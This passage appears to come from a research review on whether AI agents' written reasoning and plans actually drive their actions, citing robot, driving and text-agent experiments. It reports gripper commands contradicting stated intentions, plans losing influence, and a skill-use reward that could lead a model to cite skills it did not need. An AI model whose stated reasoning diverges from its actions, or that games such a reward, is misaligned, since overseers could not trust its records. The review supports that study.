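None of the differences is statistically significant, although a true effect of up to about ten percentage points remains possible. The text did influence the robot, since the gripper command changed in 19% to 27% of the edited cases, depending on the edit. But the changes had little to do with what the text said, and gibberish altered the command more often than reversing the action did.

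Karnik and colleagues also checked what the gripper did after the model wrote that it would grasp or release something. The gripper moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time, moved the other way 14.9% of the time, and stayed within 2 millimetres of its position 76.1% of the time. The 9.0% may understate how often the gripper followed the text, because the arm may need more than ten movements to reach a pot before grasping it. The movements in the wrong direction are harder to explain. When the model wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

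Another experiment on the same model gave a different result. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, replaced the names of objects in the person's instruction, in the model's own text, or in both. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They used ten tasks that share one tabletop scene and ran 600 episodes for each condition:

| Person's instruction | Model's text | Task success |
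|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

Supplying the correct text while the instruction was still wrong raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%, with improvement on all ten tasks. The text evidently affects which object the robot acts on but doesn't fully determine it, since success remained 38 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points. They didn't test the wrong instruction with no text, so some of the improvement may come from removing misleading text.

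The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. All ten tasks in this experiment start from the same scene, so the camera image doesn't show which task the robot should do. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more about the task, wrong object names in the model's text lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. The main tests by Karnik and colleagues covered all four sets. Their edits were also narrower, changing one kind of claim at a time. These results suggest that the model relies on its text mainly when the task is hard to infer from the scene.

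If so, training a robot to state its subgoal won't necessarily make it act on the statement. In *RoboSemanticBench* (2026), a model had to answer a question by choosing the right block, and it learned to name the block before moving. This recovered some of its ability to select the target, but its movements did not reliably match the answer it wrote.

A driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, responded more consistently to the text it wrote. Karnik and colleagues describe a case in which it approached a yellow left-turn arrow and wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When they replaced this with text about stopping for the arrow, the model planned to slow to a stop, and the error in its planned route fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. They then trained a separate model to detect mistakes in the text as it appeared and steer the wording towards a correct version.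 In 300 difficult simulated drives, this reduced the share of drives with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. The same technique corrected many of DeepThinkVLA's statements about grasping, but that model's task success stayed at about 78%.

A written plan can quickly lose its influence on an agent that works in text. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write a plan early in ALFWorld tasks. They then replayed each run with and without the plan in the model's history and compared the activations. On a scale where 0 means no difference in direction, the difference was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. The model may still have been following the plan, because its later messages could repeat parts of it and the researchers measured activations, not actions. In another model, Qwen3, the difference grew over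 time. HiPER repeats the current subgoal at every turn, which might keep its influence from fading.

In a separate test, Mehta and Datta deleted most of the agent's history as it worked. Its success rate fell from 56.7% to 22.0%, and keeping the plan did not help (20.7%). The agent evidently depended much more on its earlier observations and actions than on the plan.

Actions that match a plan are weak evidence that the plan caused them. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by programming agents under eight variations of a plan and found that agents without a plan fell back on routines from their training. An agent that ignored its written plan would still appear to follow it if its routine happened to match.

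### A readable choice without a readable reason

Even when the words control the actions, they may not explain why the model chose that subgoal. HiPER's output format includes the subgoal but not the reason for it. A reader who sees SWITCH followed by "cool the cup" knows what the agent will try to do next. The decision to switch came from the model's probabilities for KEEP and SWITCH, which training shaped using estimated returns that the log doesn't show.

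Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ARISE*, show how far apart the two can be. Their language model solves mathematics problems with the help of a library of written skills, each with a name, a key insight, a step-by-step method and a way to check the answer. To choose a skill, the model calculates how likely it would be to write each document itself after reading the problem:

$$s_k = \sum_{l} \log \pi\left(m_k^{(l)} \mid \text{problem},\, m_k^{(<l)}\right)$$

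Here m_k^(l) is token l of document k, and m_k^(<l) is everything before it. The model usually picks the document with the highest score. A person can read the chosen document and compare all the scores, which is more than most selection policies allow. But a score doesn't show which part of the problem made the document seem relevant. The score is also a sum of log probabilities, which are never positive, so extra words tend to lower it. A short document could therefore score higher than a more useful long one. Li and colleagues give all the documents the same format to limit such effects.

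Their reward gives a correct solution 2 points if the model used a skill and 1 point if it didn't. The model can therefore learn to use skills on problems it would have solved without them, and a reader who sees a skill in the record might wrongly conclude that the solution depended on it.

Alpamayo 1.5 writes reasons, such as accelerating because the light for going straight is green. Karnik and colleagues replaced the manoeuvre and the reason together, so their substitution shows that the text affects the driving but not that the green light led the model to choose to accelerate. A researcher could test the reason by changing only that light in the camera image and seeing whether the model still chooses to accelerate. Checking that the light is green is not enough, because the model may have chosen to accelerate for another reason, such as a car in front pulling away.
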